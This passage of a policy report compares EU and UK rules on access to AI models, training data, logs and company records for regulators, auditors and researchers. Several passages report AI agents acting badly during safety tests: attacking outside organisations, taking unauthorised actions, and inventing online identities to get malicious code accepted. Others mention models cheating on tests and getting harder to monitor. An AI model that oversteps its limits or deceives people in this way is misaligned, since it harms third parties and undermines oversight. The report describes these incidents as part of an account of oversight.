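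The EU has let the regulator decide what access it needs for its own evaluations. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had supported the broad powers in the draft regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but the Commission specifies what the company must provide. It can still ask for source code, weights and everything that employees can see. The companies won some smaller concessions, including at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings instead of 14, and a right to raise concerns about the experts the Commission appoints.

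## How the EU AI Act divides access

Of the four views described so far, the EU AI Act comes closest to the one that favours public authorities. The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights. Private auditors have a guaranteed role only in a few product markets, and the public must rely mostly on summaries that companies write about themselves.

The Act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks (large language models are an example), and another for AI systems, the products that companies build from models or other software. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces the rules for models, and national regulators enforce most of the rules for products. Lawmakers passed the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, postponed many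 duties for products and put some products under the AI Office.

### Questions first, then tests

A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation about it, including how it trained the model, where the data came from and how much computing power it used. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

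Enforcement normally begins with a request for information. *Article 91* lets the European Commission ask a company for its documentation and any further information needed to check compliance. The Commission can hold informal talks with the company first. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers can reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

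The AI Office can test a model itself if documents are not enough to check compliance. Article 92 of the Act also lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, even if it has not asked for documents first. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Article 90 requires the panel to give reasons for an alert. The panel cannot demand documents from a company, but it can ask the Commission to do so if the information is necessary for its work. Its members will therefore find it much easier to send an alert about a model they can use than about one that a company keeps internal.

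The Commission can order a company to add safeguards to a model, restrict it or withdraw it. Under Article 101, it can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that refuses access or misleads officials. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each formal step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

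The Act's rules on models do not give officials the power that nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have to enter offices and question employees. Officials who want to know why a test disappeared from a safety report have to ask the company, which decides who drafts the answer. Employees can still come forward themselves, and the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

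### What the Commission can demand for an evaluation

The European Commission must adopt a decision that lists what it wants, on what terms and by when, before it gets access to a model. Under the implementing regulation it adopted in July, the list can include ordinary queries, source code, weights and the servers that host the model. Evaluators can also ask for white-box access, which lets them inspect and change the model's internal state while they interact with it. For example, an evaluator could watch the activations as a model refuses a question about explosives, alter some of them, and see whether the model then gives instructions.

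The regulation also bars the company from imposing technical or other limits that would seriously impede the evaluation, and it lets the Commission set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. These rules should make it harder for companies to give evaluators a weaker model at busy times, as some have done. The Commission can also have a company stop recording the evaluators' activity, but only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require.

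The list does not mention training data. The Commission could request it as additional information, or argue that it is covered by the regulation's provision for demanding the same access that employees have. Either approach might work, but national regulators have a much clearer right to the training data for a high-risk product.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It will usually choose them through an open call, and it can keep a list of approved experts for later work. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire evaluators through public procurement. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. Experts must protect what they see, and the Commission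 must check their security arrangements before appointing them.

The final regulation has stricter rules on experts than the March draft. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, objected for the Future of Life Institute that the draft did not require experts to declare conflicts of interest, and asked for a power to dismiss those who lost their independence. The final regulation includes both the requirement and the power. The Commission can also dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets or whom a company "manifestly and unequivocally" proves to be unsuitable. That high standard of proof should make it hard for companies to delay an evaluation by objecting to the evaluators.

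The final text omits several of Uuk's other requests. Experts can take a job with an AI company as soon as their appointment ends. A business that complains about the model it depends on gets no special protection for its identity. The Commission does not have to publish a summary of an evaluation's findings, so the public may never learn the result, or even that an evaluation took place.

### How much access is appropriate

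The regulation requires access to be "appropriate" but gives no test for this. CCIA Europe had wanted officials to have to try queries before asking for weights, but the regulation does not require this. It also sets no minimum time for an evaluation and does not mention versions of the model without safety training, which Uuk had asked the Commission to include. Evaluators need these versions to find out what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. A company's employees usually have them, so the Commission can probably demand them, but the company could dispute this.

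A loose standard is useful because methods for examining models change quickly, and a fixed list of permitted techniques would soon be out of date. But a company that considers a demand excessive can challenge it in the EU courts, so judges may eventually decide what the word means. Until they do, each demand for weights could lead to a long dispute in which the company can afford more lawyers than the AI Office.

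### Who may read the secrets

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and private assessors to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may ask only for data strictly necessary for their task. They must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. They can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if those regulators have signed a confidentiality arrangement.

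Companies that face a fine have the most elaborate arrangement for access to confidential information. Such a company receives the documents that the European Commission cites against it, with others' secrets redacted. It can also hire a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may normally read the whole file unredacted but may not tell the company what they have read. The Commission can require them to read some documents at its premises. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, the Commission must be informed. The EU could use a similar arrangement to let independent researchers check an evaluation, but the regulation provides it only for the defence.

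### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The Act requires developers to test systemic-risk models but does not require them to use outside testers. The commitment to use outside testers comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, but those that do not sign it have to show this in another way. Most of the large American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

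Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a systemic-risk model before release. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Such a search may well fail, because so few people do this work.

The code says evaluators should get "adequate" access, information and time. That word is vague, and the company is the first to interpret it. Charnock and colleagues thought that even AL1, their lightest access level, would satisfy the code. Companies make a firmer commitment not to store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and answers without permission.

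Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Each company publishes its criteria for applicants and chooses the evaluators from those who apply. It can offer access through an interface, on its premises or on hardware it supplies.

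The code also contains a safe harbour like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed. Signatories promise not to sue these evaluators or suspend their accounts because of their testing or what they publish. In return, the evaluators must follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws, and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. The company can normally delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would make the risk much worse.

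This arrangement is better than what most outside testers had when Longpre and colleagues studied the companies' terms of service. But it covers only evaluators whom the company has admitted, and only systemic risks. The code lists four: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It would not cover a researcher studying whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men.

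### What the public can read about models

All providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the Commission's template, they must list the main public data sets and state whether they used licensed material or data from their own users. For scraped websites, large providers must list the top tenth of domains by the amount of content taken. A newspaper can therefore find out whether its website was a major source. The summary does not let novelists check whether a provider used a particular book, or let researchers check whether a model was trained on the questions in a public test.

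Compliance has been poor. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that by August 2026 many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none at all.

Signatories of the code also publish summaries of their safety reports, with high-level descriptions of the risks they found and the safeguards they use. They only have to publish what is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken the safeguards. The AI Office gets the full report, but readers of the summary cannot tell how much the company has left out. The code does not require an outside reviewer to check the redactions, although METR did this for Anthropic's sabotage report.

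Anyone who suspects a breach involving an AI system can complain to the national authority. For models, the Act gives a formal right to complain only to downstream providers, the businesses that build products on them. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a general complaint tool as well as a separate channel for downstream providers. A complaint may prompt an investigation, but it does not entitle the complainant to see the evidence.

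### What regulators can see in high-risk products

An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts, or if its purpose is on a list in the Act. The list includes hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, border control and much police work. Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce these rules.

The AI Act gives these authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets that its developer used for training, validation and testing, where this is relevant and necessary to their work (Future of Life Institute, *Article 74*). The access can be remote. An authority that suspected a hiring tool of discrimination could therefore search the training data for the cause. Under general EU product law, authorities can also take a product apart, and they can buy it under a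 false identity so that the company can't prepare a special version for the inspector.

Source code is harder to get. An authority must give reasons and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the company's data and documents, or shown that they were insufficient. This is close to the sequence that CCIA Europe wanted for general-purpose models. Oddly, a national regulator must try or rule out other checks before it reads the code of a hiring tool, while the Commission can ask for the code of a far more valuable model at the start of an evaluation. The difference makes some sense if general-purpose models pose larger and less familiar risks, but the rules do not depend on how serious the suspected harm is.

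Under the original Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, could ask companies directly for the documents that the Act requires. The 2026 amendments send them to the market surveillance authority instead, which must supply the material or get it from the company without undue delay. Companies now have only one authority to answer to, but an equality commission investigating a welfare algorithm depends on that authority to pass on its request, and the authority may have more urgent work.

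### Where private auditors come in

A notified body is an organisation, often a private one, that an EU state has approved to check products before sale. Annex VII of the Act gives it full access to the data sets when its task requires this. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must run its own. It can also examine the trained model, including its parameters (weights), but only after all other reasonable methods have failed.

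Most high-risk systems are never assessed by a notified body. Companies that sell software for hiring, credit scoring or exam marking check it themselves. Among the uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems such as facial recognition may need an outside assessment, and their developers can usually avoid it by following official technical standards in full. For medical devices and other regulated products, the need for an outside assessment depends on existing product laws. The EU therefore requires less outside checking of hiring tools than New York City does, even though the city's audits have weaknesses.

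The amendments change who chooses the auditor for some products. If a high-risk system comes under the AI Office and needs an outside assessment, the Commission chooses a notified body to do it on the Commission's behalf. The company pays the fee, but the Commission can take the work away if the body does it badly. This resembles the arrangement Stein and colleagues described, in which an authority appoints the expert.

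Auditors may still have trouble checking for discrimination, because they need to know people's ethnicity, health or religion to compare how a system treats different groups. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendments includes a new article that lets companies process such sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions, including that no other party may receive or access the data. This protects the people concerned, but it seems to prevent an outside auditor from repeating the company's analysis.

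### Logs, the public database and the new dates

High-risk systems must automatically log events while they run, to help identify dangerous situations and monitor how the system works after release. The system's maker and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. A regulator can get the maker's logs by giving a reason. Notified bodies and the public have no separate right to them.

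The Act does not require logs for ordinary chatbots. It does require them for high-risk systems, but it leaves most of the contents to the developer, so a log may contain much less than a record of conversations would. The Act is more specific about facial recognition and similar systems, whose logs must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

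Companies must register most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list in a public EU database. Entries describe a system's purpose, the information it uses and how it works in general terms, and include the instructions for use. Police, migration and border systems go into a section that only authorities can see.

A company can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though its purpose is on the list, for example because it only does a narrow administrative task. It still has to register the system. The original Act also required a short summary of the company's reasons and a list of the countries where it sold the system, but the amendments removed both requirements. The public can still see which legal exception the company relied on, but not its argument. This is a loss because companies have an interest in avoiding the high-risk rules, and outsiders could have compared their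 arguments.

People also have some rights over particular decisions. For example, if a bank uses a high-risk system to help decide to refuse someone a loan, that person can ask the bank to explain the system's role. Public bodies and some companies must assess how a high-risk system might affect people's rights before they use it, and send the results to the regulator. The Commission is consulting on a form for these assessments until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

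Most of this does not apply yet. The main duties for the listed uses, such as hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Article 74 is already in force, but until these duties apply, regulators will find few of the documents and logs that the Act will require.

The high-risk rules also will not apply to a hiring tool that a company puts on the market before December 2027, as long as its design never changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an old tool for years without creating any of the records described above. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

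### Chatbots and platforms under the AI Office

The amendments give the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds. National authorities remain responsible for some systems built on the developer's own model, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and policing.

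For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has most of the powers that the model rules lack. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The police can help if someone obstructs them, and they need a judge's permission where national law requires it. They can also order access to a system, explanations of how it works, and the preservation of data. The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates. The amendments also allow remote inspections, which will probably be more useful because many leading developers have their main offices in the United States, where EU officials have no right of entry.

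In the earlier medical assistant example, if the invented company had built its own model, the AI Office could order it to keep the March logs and give officials access to the filters, but only to enforce the AI Act. The assistant would probably not be high-risk unless the company sold it as a medical device, and the Act does not regulate whether an advertised error rate is true. Consumer protection authorities handle such claims. The AI Office could not simply send them the logs, because the amendments allow it to use information it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

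The Commission has not yet settled how these investigations will work. It published draft rules on 12 October 2026 and took comments until 9 November. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that companies would again see the full evidence only through outside advisers, and that the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supports the draft but asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

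The public gets slightly more information about AI systems than about models. When the AI Office finds that a system has broken the rules, or accepts binding promises from a company, it must publish its decision, including the names of the companies and any penalties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety advice. The answers could show what companies mean by "adequate" access, but the Commission does not have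 to publish them.

The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a summary of their training data. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not answering.

In October the AI Office asked OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and asked Anthropic about three organisations that its Claude model had attacked during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the companies had volunteered documents but officials had found them insufficient. Uuk reports that by November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

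*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission can investigate much further than METR if it has to, but more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, it was still working from written answers. By then, METR had investigated inside OpenAI, with the company's consent.

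The Act may also not cover these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Act does not apply, the AI Office might have no authority over a dangerous model that a company uses only for its own research.

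The AI Office is also short of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Office's powers took effect. Stein and colleagues estimate that testing a single model for a month could require, at the high end, nearly three times that many. Outside experts will help, but developers hire from the same small group of specialists. The amendments promise the AI Office "adequate resources" without giving it a budget, though they let it recover its costs from companies whose AI systems break the rules.

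A group of non-profits, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders about this problem in November. According to Uuk's summary of their letter, the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that models on the market before August 2025 will not face full enforcement until August 2027.

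### The grid under the EU's rules

Some of the duties below have not yet taken effect. "Models" means general-purpose models, and "high-risk" means high-risk AI systems. The commitments in the Code of Practice are voluntary.

| | Public authorities | Accredited auditors and outside evaluators | The public, including researchers and journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models: documentation and further information on request. High-risk: full access to data sets | Models: no right. High-risk: full access for notified bodies, where the law involves them | Models: published summary. High-risk: general description in the database |
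| The model | Models: anything from queries to weights. High-risk: tests, with source code as a last resort | Models: "adequate" access under the code. High-risk: trained model as a last resort for notified bodies | Ordinary use of the product |
| The system around it (filters, system prompts, tools) | Access and explanations on order for systems under the AI Office; tests by national authorities | Models: versions with few safeguards under the code. High-risk: tests by notified bodies | Ordinary use, plus instructions for high-risk systems |
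| Deployment logs | Models: information on request. High-risk: logs on a reasoned request. AI Office systems: orders to preserve data | No specific right | No right |
| Company records and staff | Models: documents, but no interviews. AI Office systems: inspections and questions to staff | High-risk: technical documents and quality procedures for notified bodies | Summaries of safety reports; published decisions about AI systems |

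Private auditors have no legal right to examine a general-purpose model. They can evaluate one only if the Commission appoints them or the company invites them, and an invited auditor still has no right to see the logs.

The largest gap, shown in the right-hand column, is for independent researchers, who have no right of access under the Act beyond what the public can see. A university team that wants to search a model for a backdoor has to ask its developer for access, and if the developer refuses, the Act gives the team no way to appeal. Vetted researchers may be able to get some of ChatGPT's data under the Digital Services Act, but that law was written for platforms and does not mention a model's weights.

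## How the United Kingdom divides access

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. Its government tests the most advanced models through the AI Security Institute, which depends on the companies' consent. Existing regulators have strong legal powers, but only within their own fields. The government hopes a market of private assurers will grow to do most other checks. "Assurance" is the usual British term for checking AI systems, including by audit.

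### The AI bill that has not arrived

By early 2025 the government had agreed with a parliamentary committee that Britain needed AI legislation. It promised to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and to give the institute a basis in law, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But the 2026 King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for legislation, included no standalone AI bill, as SecurityBrief UK noted.

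Compulsory powers over AI came under discussion again over the summer. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reports a call in July for a regulator that could compel access to models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the government was considering compulsory testing before release in August, after AI agents had reached real systems during the institute's tests. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) adds that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

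On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much larger power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. The bill lets regulators designate "critical suppliers" to essential services, and Smith argues that an AI developer could be designated if an energy company used its model. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the government has left the details to secondary legislation and a consultation with industry.

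Smith fears that more regulation would make companies slower to release models in Britain, and cites research that, compared with the United States, they already delay or withhold 7% of releases there and 11% in the EU. Britain had no law on access to frontier models, so such a law can't have caused the British delays, but it could add to them.

Others wanted a more explicit power. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment in Parliament to give the AI Security Institute powers of inspection and enforcement. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of a legal power to obtain access to models. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release.

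Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory independent testing the next day. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he warned Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. The government would rather negotiate common safeguards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027.

### What the AI Security Institute gets to see

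The institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. The AI minister told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that it had more than 100 technical staff. The institute reported in its Frontier AI Trends Report that it had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025.

The government has signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The detailed terms for testing each model are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company may delay or cut a report.

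Companies have given UK AISI much more access than an ordinary user has. It has tested early versions of models, including a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 from before its release. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described what they had provided for tests of their safeguards. Anthropic supplied several versions of its filters, the scores those filters produced and internal documents. OpenAI supplied a model without the usual training to refuse, and the chain of thought of the monitor that screens for dangerous requests. UK AISI has also examined models' chains of thought to see whether they mention cheating on its tests.

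This access goes beyond AL1, the lightest level proposed by Charnock and colleagues, and includes parts of AL2. It does not include the activations and gradients that AL3 requires. The institute has tested a secure enclave for evaluations, and RUSI has studied how to make deeper access safer.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives a recent example of the institute's terms of access. The institute ran a simulated attack on a company network with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The results therefore describe the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. All three models named in the results came from OpenAI, but the institute expects to test other companies' models later.

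UK AISI publishes some of its findings and gives others only to the developer. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. In 2024 the institute published results for four large language models without naming them, but it now names models and can publish awkward results. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, for example, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, invented online identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The report was embarrassing for both the companies and the institute, which had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber filters.

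Anthropic acknowledged the episode and paused some outside cyber evaluations. On 1 September it launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic was working to widen access. The timing might suggest that the company was reacting to the bad publicity, but export restrictions or protectionism could also explain the decision. In June the United States had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and a related model, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites British officials' concern about growing protectionism among American technology companies.

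By October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That month Narayan told Parliament that the government had been working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to unreleased models. The institute's access therefore seems to depend partly on Washington as well as on the companies. The Commons committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will report incidents, or act when the institute's assessment differs from its own.

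The institute concentrates on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would probably not check how often the invented company's assistant gives dangerous medical advice, and it has no right to see the logs.

### Regulators with compulsory powers

Several British regulators can force a company to hand over evidence, but none of those described below can demand a model simply because it may be dangerous. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that many regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise.

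| Regulator | Where it can act | Training data | The model | Deployment logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner | Any use of personal data | Yes, if it includes personal data | As far as needed to check data protection | Yes, if they concern identifiable people |
| Ofcom | Social networks, search engines and other services under the Online Safety Act | If relevant to online safety | Live demonstrations and tests | Yes, for services the act covers |
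| Financial regulators | Authorised firms and designated critical suppliers | If the firm or supplier has it | If the firm or supplier has it | Yes, for the firm's own systems |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition and consumer cases; designated technology companies | If relevant to the case | Tests by designated companies | If relevant to the case |

The Information Commissioner probably has the widest reach, because training data and chatbot logs nearly always contain personal data. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, an assessment notice can require a company to admit the Commissioner's staff, show them documents and equipment, explain its systems and make employees available for interview. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets the Commissioner make the company pay for a report by an approved expert. A company that ignores a notice can be fined up to £17.5 million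 or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers could help establish whether a chatbot reveals people's medical details but not whether it would help someone make a nerve agent.

The Commissioner's office also does audits by agreement. In 2023 and 2024 it audited suppliers of AI hiring tools and found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred a candidate's sex and ethnicity from their name. The office made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. New York's bias audits might not have revealed either practice.

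Foreign companies can be harder to regulate. The Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, £7.5 million in 2022. Clearview argued that British data protection law did not cover its work, and the Commissioner did not win the main argument on appeal until October 2025.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from online services and watch their algorithms run in real time. It can also order tests, interview staff, enter premises and appoint a "skilled person" to write a report at the company's expense. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it does certain things, such as search the web or let users share content. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that Grok had made. The following month Ofcom said it could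 not investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok service. Ministers then promised to apply the act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots.

If a bank uses AI to refuse loans, the Financial Conduct Authority can demand its records of those decisions. It can also appoint a skilled person, an arrangement much like the one Stein and colleagues recommend for auditors. But a bank that bought the system from a developer may not have the weights or training data. The Treasury can designate important suppliers to the financial sector as critical third parties, which lets the regulators question them directly. Designation is meant to protect financial stability, so it would be an awkward way to investigate a biased lending model.

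The CMA has its strongest powers over companies it has designated as having "strategic market status". In October 2025 it designated Google in search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. It can require designated companies to carry out tests and demonstrations. Its consumer powers cover many more companies. If the invented company advertised its medical assistant to British consumers with a misleading error rate, the CMA could demand the evidence behind the figure and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The EU's AI Office could not do this under the AI Act.

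### Private assurance and the 2025 roadmap

In 2024 the government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain, only 84 of which specialised in it. It published a Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap in September 2025 to help the market grow. The roadmap identifies four obstacles: uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information and too little innovation.

Assurers often need confidential material that companies hesitate to share. The roadmap calls for a group of assurers, professional bodies and other experts to work out what information different kinds of assurance require, as a basis for guidance. The roadmap doesn't give assurers a right to that information. For example, a hospital that hires an assurer to check a diagnostic tool could cooperate fully and still be unable to provide the training data, because the developer has it.

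The government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting the firms that provide assurance. It chose to start with professionals. An accreditation body needs agreed standards to judge firms against, and the government thought standards for AI assurance were not mature enough. Accrediting firms too soon could give customers confidence in methods that nobody had properly tested. A professional scheme can start with skills and a code of ethics, and the roadmap asks the same group of experts to draft both.

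This order is cautious and probably sensible. But certifying assurers will not make developers open their files, and a certified professional can still work for a firm that depends on the company it checks. Brundage and colleagues would address such problems with standard contracts and an overseer that could punish lenient auditors. The roadmap proposes no such overseer.

It is also less ambitious than some earlier proposals. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) called for a three-year plan to introduce compulsory assurance standards and suggested using £10 million of the institute's budget to develop assurance technologies. The government offered an £11 million innovation fund, to open in 2026, but kept assurance voluntary.

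Progress since then has been modest. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised further details "in the coming months" of support for verifying claims about AI systems. Narayan said the government would also explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help. A month later the Commons committee still listed independent verification of safety claims among the ten gaps it had identified, although it thought Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance.

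### What researchers and the public can find out

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring services covered by the Online Safety Act to share information with independent researchers studying online safety. Researchers cannot use the 2025 act to demand data until those regulations exist. In July 2025 Ofcom set out three options for giving researchers access: clarify the existing law, create new duties with a regulator to enforce them, or manage access through an independent intermediary. The third is closest to what Harrington and Vermeulen recommend for AI models.

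Even a generous scheme would leave out most AI systems. A researcher could not use it to examine a hiring tool or search a model for a backdoor.

The public also has no right to know what a model was trained on. While the 2025 act was going through Parliament, the House of Lords voted repeatedly to make AI developers disclose their use of copyrighted works. The Commons rejected the amendments, and the final act only required the government to publish reports on the subject. British authors can still read the training summary that the EU requires, if the developer has published one.

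Britain has done more to inform the public about the government's own algorithms. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies explain why they use an algorithmic tool, how it works, what data it uses and what risks they have considered. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact directly with the public. Central government departments have had to complete these records since February 2024, with exceptions for matters such as national security. Local councils and police forces can choose whether to take part.

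Departments were slow to comply. In November 2024 *The Guardian* reported that none had registered a tool since the standard became compulsory. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025, and more have followed since. The total is hard to judge without a full list of the tools departments use, and departments themselves decide which tools belong on the register.

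People can also request documents under freedom of information law. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the welfare department's internal assessment of software it used to look for fraud in benefit claims. The assessment had found that the software treated people differently according to their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had already done the analysis, so campaigners only needed to see the results. The law covers public bodies, so a similar report inside a private company could have stayed secret.

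### The grid under the UK's rules

Here "regulators" means the four in the earlier table, acting within their own fields.

| | Public authorities | Accredited auditors and private assurers | The public, including researchers and journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Institute: by consent. Regulators: relevant data on demand | No right; whatever the client or developer agrees to share | No summary required; descriptions for some government tools |
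| The model | Institute: early versions by consent, some without safety training. Regulators: some tests and demonstrations | No right; access by contract | Ordinary use of the product |
| The system around it (filters, system prompts, tools) | Institute: separate tests of filters by consent. Regulators: explanations and some live demonstrations | No right; access by contract | Ordinary use, plus published records for some government tools |
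| Deployment logs | Institute: no right. Regulators: relevant logs on demand | No right; access by contract | No right; possible future access to online services' data for vetted researchers |
| Company records and staff | Institute: by consent. Regulators: documents, interviews and some inspections | No right; access by contract | Freedom of information requests to public bodies only |

The biggest difference from the EU, shown in the first column, is that the European Commission can demand a general-purpose model's weights, while Britain's institute has to ask even for an early version. But the institute has three years' experience of testing and far more technical staff than the AI Office's evaluation unit. This autumn the institute was testing a new model while the AI Office was relying on companies' written answers.

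The EU gives notified bodies a right to examine some high-risk products, and its Code of Practice commits signatories to using outside evaluators. Private auditors in Britain have to negotiate all their access. The EU also gives the public more information about training data than Britain does, and a slow but working route to platform data. Britain's register of government algorithms is already open, whereas the EU's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

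## Does deeper access change what auditors find?

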